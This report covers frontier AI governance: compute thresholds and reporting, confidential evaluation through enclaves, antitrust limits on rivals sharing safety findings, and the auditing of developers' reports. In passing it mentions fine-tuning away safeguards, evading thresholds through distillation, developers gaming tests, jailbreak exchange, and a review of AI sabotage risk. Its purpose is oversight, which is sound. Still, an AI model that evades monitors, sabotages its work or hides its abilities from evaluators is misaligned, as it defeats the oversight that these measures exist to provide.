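A company that modifies someone else's model may also become responsible for it if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone could fine-tune away a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that, so this rule will rarely apply to the modifications that worry safety researchers most.

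The duties are now enforceable. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A July amendment postponed other parts of the law but left these duties on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold has drawn more criticism than the deadline. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26.

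**California's** law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), it covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model that reaches this threshold, and places stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The count includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law does not mention synthetic data by name, so B could argue that its total is 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP and that the law does not cover it.

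California uses compute to determine which developers have duties, but doesn't require them to report it. The duties that Kodama and Chen describe include reporting critical incidents. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. None of the duties described requires a developer to notify the state that a large training run has begun. A government that wants advance warning of a particular model would need to add that requirement.

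The US Commerce Department proposed a fuller compute report in September 2024, after piloting a survey of companies earlier that year. The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden that set separate reporting triggers for models and for clusters, the groups of connected chips on which developers train them. The trigger for models was 10^26 operations. A cluster qualified if it was in a single data centre, had a fast enough internal network and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

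Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama would need about six months for the same run, so a developer could train a model above the model trigger on a cluster far below the cluster trigger. The government therefore learned about models in training from the model trigger, and about the capacity to train them very quickly from the cluster trigger.

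According to *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), companies would have reported every quarter on their relevant activities in that quarter and their plans for the next six months. The reports would have included results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and any steps the company had taken in response. The government also wanted to know how companies protected their models and who held copies of the parameters. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, argued that each quarter's report would mean little without a starting point, and asked for the first one to cover everything the company had done up to that date.

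The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that called for it, so nobody knows how well quarterly reporting would have worked. The design is still worth borrowing from because it is the only one of the three that combined compute, future plans and test results in one report.

### When a report should be due

An early report gives a government more time, but the developer knows less when it writes one. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's knowledge typically grows:

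- Three to twelve months before a run, it knows its maximum computing capacity but has only a rough idea of the model.
- Two to six weeks before, small-scale experiments give it a more reliable estimate.
- In the last days or weeks before the run, it settles the configuration and commits the chips.
- When the run ends, usually two to six months after it began, the developer knows the actual total.

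They recommend a first notice when the developer commits the chips, another when training is complete, and a third when the model is final. The first would reach the government before the developer uses most of the compute. The EU's two-week allowance means the notice can come later. If B made its estimate the day before starting, its notice could arrive 13 days into the run and still be on time.

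Whether those two weeks matter depends on what the government wants to do. If it needs four weeks to find testers and prepare a test network, a notice at the start of a two-month run leaves enough time. If it might ask B to improve its security before training, it needs the notice before the run begins, because a thief could steal a partly trained model. If a designer cannot name anything the government would do before the run, there is little reason to require the earlier date.

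For A, B and C, a run report to the government could have four parts:

- **Before the run**, when the developer commits the chips, it sends the expected FLOP with a range, the number and type of chips, and the planned start and end dates.
- **During the run**, it sends an update only if the estimate changes by more than 30%, the end date moves by more than a month, or the run stops.
- **After the run**, it sends totals from both formulas, with a separate line for each kind of work.
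- **After later training**, it sends a new total whenever the compute has grown by a tenth since the last report.

The final report should carry the same code letter as the model's evaluation report, so that officials can match an ability with the compute used to reach it. They could then see, for example, that three developers had reached the same ability, each with less compute than the one before.

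The fourth part is necessary because developers increasingly keep training a model after its main run. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was used after the main run. If developers move to continuous training, runs will have no clear beginning or end, and a fixed quarterly report would work better than one that depends on a start date.

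Some developers will make many versions of one model. The Forum would require a report on only the best version in each six-month period, because assessing all of them would cost a lot and add little. This is reasonable for compute, since the versions share most of their training. But the Forum would let the developer decide which version is best, and the best version for customers may not be the best at attacking networks. Evaluation reports should therefore cover any version with a dangerous ability, even if the developer considers that version second-best.

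### Runs, clusters and whole companies

A report on a single run doesn't show how the company is using the rest of its chips, and the counting rules exclude exploratory research by design.

Suppose C has 100,000 H100s, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. It uses 25% of them for one large run, 35% for smaller experiments and 40% to run models for customers. At 40% utilisation, the large run comes to about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and C reports it. In the next quarter, C has no large run and moves that 25% into experiments. It then has no run to report, although its experiments have grown from 35% of its chip-hours to 60%.

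A report on how the whole company divides its compute, as Dean and Larsen propose, would show this change. But it would be a poor warning system, because the percentage would be the same whether C's chips produced one very capable model or 100 small ones.

Chip-hours suit a company report better than FLOP because a company can take them from its scheduling records without estimating utilisation, which may differ between training and serving customers. The form should sort chip-hours by purpose rather than by type of calculation. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers much as it does for a customer, so a company that sorted by type of calculation might record a large training effort as serving customers. Staff may also use a finished model to write code for the next one. The form should count both uses as research and development.

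A cluster report gives the earliest warning, since a company has to acquire the chips before it can use them, but it reveals little about how the company will use them. It also becomes less informative when a developer spreads one run over several sites. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the executive order measured each data centre separately, while researchers were already developing ways to train across slower connections between sites. Two linked clusters of 60,000 H100s would each fall below the order's threshold but together exceed it.

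The government could count all the chips that work on one model, wherever they are and whoever owns them. Only the developer is certain to know the full list, because a company that rents out chips sees only its own share. The developer should therefore have the duty to report the total, and records from the chips' owners can later help to check its figures.

A, B and C should begin with run reports, which serve the developers' current purpose. They could add a yearly breakdown of chip-hours if they agree to pace their research, or if a government needs it for planning. A percentage breakdown would be less sensitive than a schedule of runs, though rivals would still learn something from it.

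### Should compute decide who reports?

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that developers need compute to train a model, can estimate the amount before training, and can report a figure that others can check afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Models trained with more compute generally make more accurate predictions and are usually more capable, although individual abilities can appear suddenly and are much harder to predict.

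As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. The same article cites research suggesting that these improvements are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half years. A fixed compute threshold would then exclude some models as capable as those it covers today.

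This is a serious problem if the threshold is meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability. It matters less if the aim is to find the first models with such an ability, because the leading developers also benefit from better algorithms and have tended to use the compute they save to train larger models. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

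A recent case raises doubts even about that aim. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch attributed the drop to a shift towards reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and expected compute to rise again in the next generation. Ranking the two models by training compute would probably have put the more capable one second. A threshold does not have to rank models, though, and if both were above it, both would have received the same scrutiny. The danger is that a developer might one day use the same approach to keep a leading model below the threshold.

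Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, and reasoning models can do much better when they use more of it. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, with no difference in training. Several models can also work together. Harned describes six openly available models that together beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on a test of answers to users' requests. The Forum would count each model's compute separately unless the developer had trained them together, so no total would reflect what the combination could do.

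Harned suggests that a company could deliberately avoid the threshold through distillation. It could train a large teacher model, never sell it in the EU, and use it to train a smaller student that falls below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, so the student would not trigger the presumption. The Commission can still classify the student as a systemic risk based on its abilities, but it would need to know what they are.

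The best reply to these objections is that compute should be used to select models for closer examination, not to measure how dangerous they are. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold in this way, as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Suppose developers train 200 models in a year and 12 have a dangerous ability. A compute threshold selects 30 models, including 10 of the 12. Officials can examine 30 models far more thoroughly than 200, and the developers of the 20 harmless models lose only the time the examination takes. If crossing the threshold automatically blocked a release, those developers would have a fair complaint.

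The filter still misses two dangerous models, and lowering the threshold enough to include them might also bring in dozens of harmless ones. A, B and C should add a second trigger based on evaluation results. If A finds that a small model can complete A's simulated network attack, it should send the government the full evaluation report and a compute report, whatever the FLOP total. The government would then learn about the ability and how little compute it took.

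## Protecting secrets and complying with competition law

If developer A protects its secrets by leaving most of them out of its reports, the reports will be of little use to developer C. A should work out why it wants to keep each item secret, because the reason determines which protection will work.

### Four reasons for secrecy

**Trade secrets** include a model's architecture, training methods and training data. C rarely needs them to repeat a test, so A can usually redact them. A few, however, affect how well a test works. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. An evaluator who sees them can get a precise result from fewer attempts, but could also use them to work out part of the model's design.

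**Model weights**, or parameters, also need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Reports don't need to contain the weights, so the danger arises mainly when an outsider tests the model. These tests can take place in a secured computing environment that the weights cannot leave.

**Dangerous knowledge** includes the prompts and tools used in A's simulated network attack. A can use tiered access, sending the full method only to the people at B and C who repair safeguards. It can also delay sharing details of an attack on its own safeguards until it has repaired those safeguards.

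Privacy matters to users, whose conversations may appear in a report on misuse, and to evaluators, who want to keep their test questions from developers. Aggregation protects users by replacing their conversations with totals. Keeping test questions private requires a secured environment or a trusted body to host them.

Each protection costs the recipient something:

| Protection | Example | What C loses |
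|---|---|---|
| Redaction | A removes its training method | A possible explanation for an odd result |
| Aggregation | A reports that 40 accounts tried the same attack | The wording it could look for in its own records |
| Delay | A waits 30 days while it repairs its model | 30 days in which it could have repaired its own |
| Tiered access | Three people at C see the full method | Checks by the rest of its staff |
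| Conclusions only | The host body tells C to test again with more attempts | The evidence it needs to judge the advice |
| Secured environment | C's test runs on A's model, and C sees only the score | The freedom to follow up a surprising answer |

Aggregation protects very little in a small group. Suppose the host body announces that the three developers' models succeed in 15% of attempts on average. A, whose model succeeds in 20%, can work out that B's and C's rates add to 25%. If B tells A its rate, A can calculate C's exactly.

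### When both sides have something to hide

An outside evaluator wants to learn a lot about developer A's model while revealing little about its test, and A wants the reverse. Bucknall and colleagues define this conflict using sets. P_A is the information A wants to keep private, and R_A is the information it needs from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same sets for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_A overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_A, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

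Developer A may not need to read the questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch the test, which reveals the questions. If the evaluator reaches the model through A's own API, A could also record everything. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because of this risk, the creators of an earlier ARC-AGI test gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully hidden set.

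Knowing how a test works can be enough to defeat it. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

There is a reasonable case for letting the developer see more of how an audit works. After an early outside audit, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known how it worked. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access to the model, without giving up their independence. They add that evaluators have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

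### Running a sealed test

One technical solution uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test could work like this:

1. A and the evaluator agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and score the answers. Both can read the program, which contains neither the weights nor the questions.
2. The enclave loads the program, computes a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
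3. A and the evaluator each check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the program they approved.
4. A sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test, gives both sides the score and erases everything else.

The score reveals little because a 100-question test has only 101 possible scores, whereas a transcript could reveal a whole question or a dangerous answer. The model's developer should still get only a few runs, because it could learn about the test by changing the model slightly and seeing how the score changes.

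A and the evaluator now have to trust the chip, rather than each other, with their secrets. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from leading manufacturers' secure processors with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. The computer should therefore be kept in a room that neither side controls, perhaps at the host body.

They also have to trust **the program**, since a flaw that both overlooked could leak the weights or the questions.

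The evaluator has to trust that A loaded the right model. The enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights, but someone must still compare it with the fingerprint of the model A releases. A also has to trust the test, because nobody can read the transcripts to check for a scorer's mistakes. OpenAI's staff caught such mistakes that way in 2025.

A trial of secure enclaves showed that the idea can work, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it ran only a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a standard score) and that its design revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Other approaches protect mainly the developer. Zero-knowledge proofs, for instance, can show that a developer ran a stated test on a stated model without revealing the weights, but in the versions Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, the developer sees the whole test.

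For now, a sealed test would suit a list of hazardous biology questions better than A's simulated network attack, which took its staff three weeks of work on prompts. For tests like the simulated attack, the host body could act as an intermediary that sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but A would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to believe the host body was neutral.

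### Why exchanges between rivals raise legal problems

Even secure sharing can be illegal if it weakens competition. Suppose company B learns from company A's compute report that A plans no large training run before the summer. B can then postpone its own run or raise its prices with less fear of losing customers. Both companies' customers may wait longer for a better model or pay more for the current one, even though the companies have not agreed on anything.

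The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which courts read as a ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever their purpose ("per se" illegal). They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, but they may also treat an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

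Sending the information through a host body does not remove the antitrust risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly gave the software current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knowing that their competitors did the same. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier, so the law is unsettled. Both cases concern prices rather than safety tests, but the lesson for a host body is that the information it passes on matters more than its neutrality.

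The table sorts the running example's information by this risk. The ratings are judgements, not legal rulings.

| Information | Risk | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| A known attack on safeguards | Low | B and C, at once |
| A fault in a test environment | Low | Every developer that might have it |
| An aggregate safety result, such as how many models resist a certain attack | Usually manageable | B and C, through the host body |
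| The test result for A's unreleased model | Moderate, because it hints at the next product | Safety staff at B and C, without A's name or release date |
| Future training runs, compute plans and release dates | High | The government |
| Prices, costs and customers | High, with no safety use | Nobody |

When one developer shares an evaluation result with another, the recipient's safety staff who read it should not also set the recipient's prices or release dates. The recipient can enforce this with separate files and a written rule, though in a small company the same few people may do both jobs.

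Compute reports are the hardest item to make safe by editing, because the sensitive details are often the useful ones. Averaging figures across developers would not help much either. Under guidance withdrawn in 2023, American agencies regarded a survey of competitors as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed and none accounted for over 25% of any figure. Three developers' compute plans would have failed this test because there are too few contributors, at least one of them must account for a third or more of any figure, and the plans describe future activity.

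Sending compute reports to a government avoids this problem. Until a suitable agency exists, the host body could hold the reports, as long as the staff who read them take no part in the exchange between developers.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faced a similar question when companies hesitated to warn one another about attacks on their computers. In April 2014 they issued a joint statement covering technical information such as the signs of an attack, the signatures of malicious software and ways to defend against it. As Mondaq's analysis explains, such information is very different from information about prices, output, customers or business strategy. In 2015 Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

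A jailbreak fits the 2014 statement well because it describes what an attacker does, but the result for A's unreleased model fits less well because it describes A's future product. That result also contains a warning, and the statement provides no way to separate the warning from the product information. The statement does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, although a judge may find it persuasive.

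General guidance has become scarcer. In 2024, the FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, they asked for comments on a replacement that might cover data sharing but did not promise to issue one, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026).

### Sharing a finding and agreeing to wait

Suppose A tells C about its network attack. C tests its model again, finds the same ability and decides by itself to delay its release by a month. Now suppose instead that A, B and C agree not to release a model before March. Even if they have the same evidence and equally good motives, they have agreed to limit what they sell. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat this as an output restriction, and that a safety justification would probably fail if the court found that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict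 output.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the society could not defend a restriction on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Some cases fall in between. According to a Lawfare article, one developer has stated publicly that it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. If B replied "we accept", a court might see an agreement even without a signed document. Agreeing on a rule can have the same effect as agreeing on a date. If the three developers agree to release no model that can complete the simulated attack until it passes a further test, their safety standard is also an agreement not to sell such a model before then.

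In its warnings, the host body should therefore tell C what to test and how, but not when to release. C should record its own reasons for any delay.

### The argument over an exemption

This distinction explains much of the disagreement in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. He acknowledged that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Both positions can be right, because a company may need no waiver to exchange jailbreaks but still need one to agree to slow development.

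Officials and former officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, then leading the division, also thought existing law left room for safety cooperation, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern.

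Almost immediately, on 18 September, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, alleging an agreement to slow development. According to Legal 500, their complaint cites as evidence Amodei's proposal and other executives' public support for it. The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that the alleged agreement is still unlawful. Public support for a proposal is weak evidence of an agreement by itself, but this private lawsuit shows why reassurance from the Justice Department may not satisfy a company's lawyers.

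New guidance would help, and the Justice Department was reportedly considering some in September. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, presents the views of a panel of competition experts. Several were still asking for guidance, but most opposed an antitrust exemption. One warned against asking competition agencies to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, because the agencies have no expertise in AI safety.

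It is hard to tell how much useful sharing the law prevents. Just Security blames antitrust fears for the lack of a coordinated response to rivals copying American models. But by April 2026, three developers were reportedly exchanging information about this copying. That month, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said only that his team was monitoring the matter, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Fear of the law may have limited or delayed the developers' cooperation, but did not prevent it.

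### European rules

An American exemption would not protect A, B and C in Europe, where Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information as unlawful without proof of actual harm, including exchanges about future production capacity and about future product characteristics that matter to consumers. A's compute plans resemble the first, and the expected abilities of its next model resemble the second.

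A single message can be enough to breach competition law. If one developer emails its release date to another, European law presumes that the recipient will take it into account in its own decisions, unless the recipient objects or reports the message to the authorities. Staff should therefore know how to refuse information as well as how to request it.

The law allows a restrictive exchange if the companies can prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers receive a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that enough competition remains. A warning that lets C repair a dangerous weakness has a good chance of passing this test. Sharing A's release date would probably fail because C can make the repair without knowing it.

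In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission objected to this limit on technical progress, even though the companies had not fixed prices. It accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a common design for the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. A shared format for evaluation reports looks much more like that common design than like the agreement to limit exhaust cleaning.

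### Comparing the legal routes

| Route | Government case | Private lawsuit | Does it cover an agreed delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Unlikely | Weaker | No |
| Business review letter | Very unlikely if the companies keep to their description | Still possible | Only if the Justice Department accepts the plan |
| Research-cooperation statute | Possible, under the rule of reason | Possible, but with lower damages | Probably not |
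| Government-convened talks | Less likely while officials supervise | Still possible | Only under a law that provides a defence |
| New legislation | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Possibly |

**Narrow scope** means limiting what members may share under the agreement and how they may use it, as the Forum's agreement does with its three categories. This takes little effort and improves the companies' position whichever other route they take, but they must still judge each doubtful case themselves.

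Companies can request a **business review letter** by describing a plan to the Justice Department, which then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The process often takes months, according to Just Security, so it is too slow for an urgent warning. A, B and C could avoid the delay by asking about the whole agreement in advance, including its procedure for urgent warnings. The agencies can also work faster, as in 2020, when they promised to answer questions about joint work on COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

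The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives two advantages to companies that register a joint research project with both antitrust agencies. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the project, and a successful plaintiff receives actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act would suit joint work on common tests better than a continuing exchange of results.

**Government-convened talks** could help with an emergency or a discussion of pace, since officials can set the agenda and stop a conversation that strays into prices. Officials' presence alone does not give the companies immunity. However, the Defense Production Act lets the president set up voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a legal defence. The government used the Act during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies, but nobody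 has tested it on AI development.

Legislation could protect companies that share information or agree to delay a model. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) proposes separate rules for each. Companies could exchange information in good faith about listed risks, including weapons, model theft and loss of control over AI. Before jointly delaying or limiting a model, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the proposed limits. In either case, they would have to prove that safety was essentially their only purpose. Recipients of the information would need internal controls to prevent other uses of it, and exchanging prices or costs would stay illegal.

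A's network attack would probably qualify, because the bill covers AI that substantially helps someone develop or use an offensive cyber weapon. A routine compute report might not, because it may not concern any listed risk. The notice requirement is the weakest part, because it involves no approval or waiting period. Three companies could notify the Department and stop releasing models the next day, and the bill sets no maximum length for the delay. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose or if the delay was likely to increase the risks overall.

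An earlier version, Latta's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, gave the government a stronger check. It required notice to the FTC as well, and companies would lose the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. That risk would have made the exemption less reassuring to companies.

The bill's future is uncertain. In mid-September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source as saying that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described a narrow exemption that senators had secured earlier in the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still proposing additions to the defence bill at the start of December.

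A, B and C can exchange jailbreaks and test faults without waiting for Congress. They should keep that exchange narrow, and get a business review letter and separate advice on European law before adding results from unreleased models. They should not discuss a common pace unless a government has convened the talks and given them a clear legal basis.

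## Checking that reports are true

Developer C's report can follow every rule on secrecy and competition and still mislead A and B. Suppose C reports that its model failed all 20 attempts at a simulated network attack. The report could be misleading in three ways:

- **A false figure.** The model succeeded three times, and someone at C changed the number or copied it wrongly.
- **An omitted result.** The model did fail all 20 attempts, but C left out a longer test with better tools, in which it succeeded five times.
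- **A true result from a weak test.** C reported everything it did, but it gave the model too few tokens to finish the attack.

All three failures can happen without dishonesty. For example, another team at C might have run the longer test without telling whoever wrote the report. The table gives judgements, rather than measurements, of which checks are likely to reveal each failure.

| Check | False figure | Omitted result | Weak test |
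|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider repeats the test | Yes, with enough attempts | Unlikely | Only if the outsider also tries a stronger test |
| An auditor reads C's documents | Yes, if they include the raw results | Only if a separate record lists every test | Often |
| An auditor interviews C's staff | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| A whistleblower comes forward | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
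| An embedded evaluator works at C | Usually | Usually, in the areas C opens up | Usually |

### Checking an evaluation result

An outsider who repeats C's test on the same version of the model, under the same conditions, may get a different score even if C reported its own truthfully. If the model's true success rate is 10%, an honest tester has a 12% chance of seeing no successes in 20 attempts (0.9^20) and a 13% chance of seeing four or more. But if the outsider runs a few hundred attempts and the success rate settles near 20%, luck becomes an unlikely explanation for C's result, because the chance of 20 failures in a row would be only about 1% (0.8^20).

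The outsider should first run the test as C described it, to check the figure, and then run a stronger one. Running only C's test would repeat its weaknesses. The outsider also needs to know that C supplied the right model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests using statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output, to confirm that the model under audit is the one customers use.

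**A document audit** can find weak evidence without access to the model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. This objection would hold even if every figure from the survey were accurate.

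Auditors can also check what a developer has removed from a public report, which readers of the public version cannot do. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to redact.

An auditor who only reads documents will struggle to notice a test that nobody wrote up. C could help by having its testing software number each test and enter it in a register before anyone knows the result. C would then have to explain any registered test that was missing from its report. In medicine, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) used a register of this kind when it compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials. According to the articles, 94% of the trials had positive results, but the regulator's analysis put the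 figure at 51%.

**Staff interviews** can reveal where practice differs from the written procedure. An auditor might ask the engineer who ran C's test what else the team tried, and separately ask a manager how C chose which result to report. The engineer may be less frank if the manager is in the room. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

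**Whistleblowing** can expose problems that no auditor thought to ask about, including deliberate concealment. But the host body cannot schedule it, and silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The host body should give staff at A, B and C a confidential contact outside their own company. For the strictest audits, Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to people who disclose unaccounted compute.

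**Embedded evaluators** can combine all these checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends giving these evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments. An evaluator who saw an odd result could ask the engineer about it the same day and look for related tests. A developer that refused a request would have to give the evaluator its reasons.

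Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. The main drawback is that on-site evaluators will see more trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may also become reluctant to criticise people they work beside every day, which is a reason to rotate evaluators.

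### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they "found no problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
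|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need strong elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, compute records, interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
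| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, full compute accounts, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

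Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company as well as individual models. An auditor could correctly find that C's public model is well controlled but never see an internal model that has fewer safeguards and can use more of C's systems. A and B would then be wrong to treat the finding as a judgement of C as a whole. Findings can also go out of date when a developer gives a model a new tool or relaxes a filter, so each audit should state which changes would invalidate its conclusions.

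A, B and C should aim for level 2 audits of their evaluation reports, since a level 1 auditor takes most of a developer's statements on trust and could easily miss an omitted result. Level 2 would cost the three developers at least $3 million for each round of audits, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Compute reports are harder to check. An auditor can rule out a large undisclosed training run only at level 3, so for now the other developers and the government will have to take part of each compute report on trust.

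### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the findings

Even an auditor with excellent access may go easy on a developer that can hire someone else next year. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) try to remove that incentive in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. The paper proposes separating this assessment work from decisions about the organisation's licence and pay.

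Developers would pay assessors indirectly, through a common fund to which the law would require them to contribute fees on a sliding scale. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies and is funded by compulsory fees on companies and brokers. The fund would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of the work, such as delivering the evidence, regardless of whether the findings were favourable.

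**The fund's administrator would choose the assessor**, with oversight from an independent committee. Assessors would bid by submitting a plan stating the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. C could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

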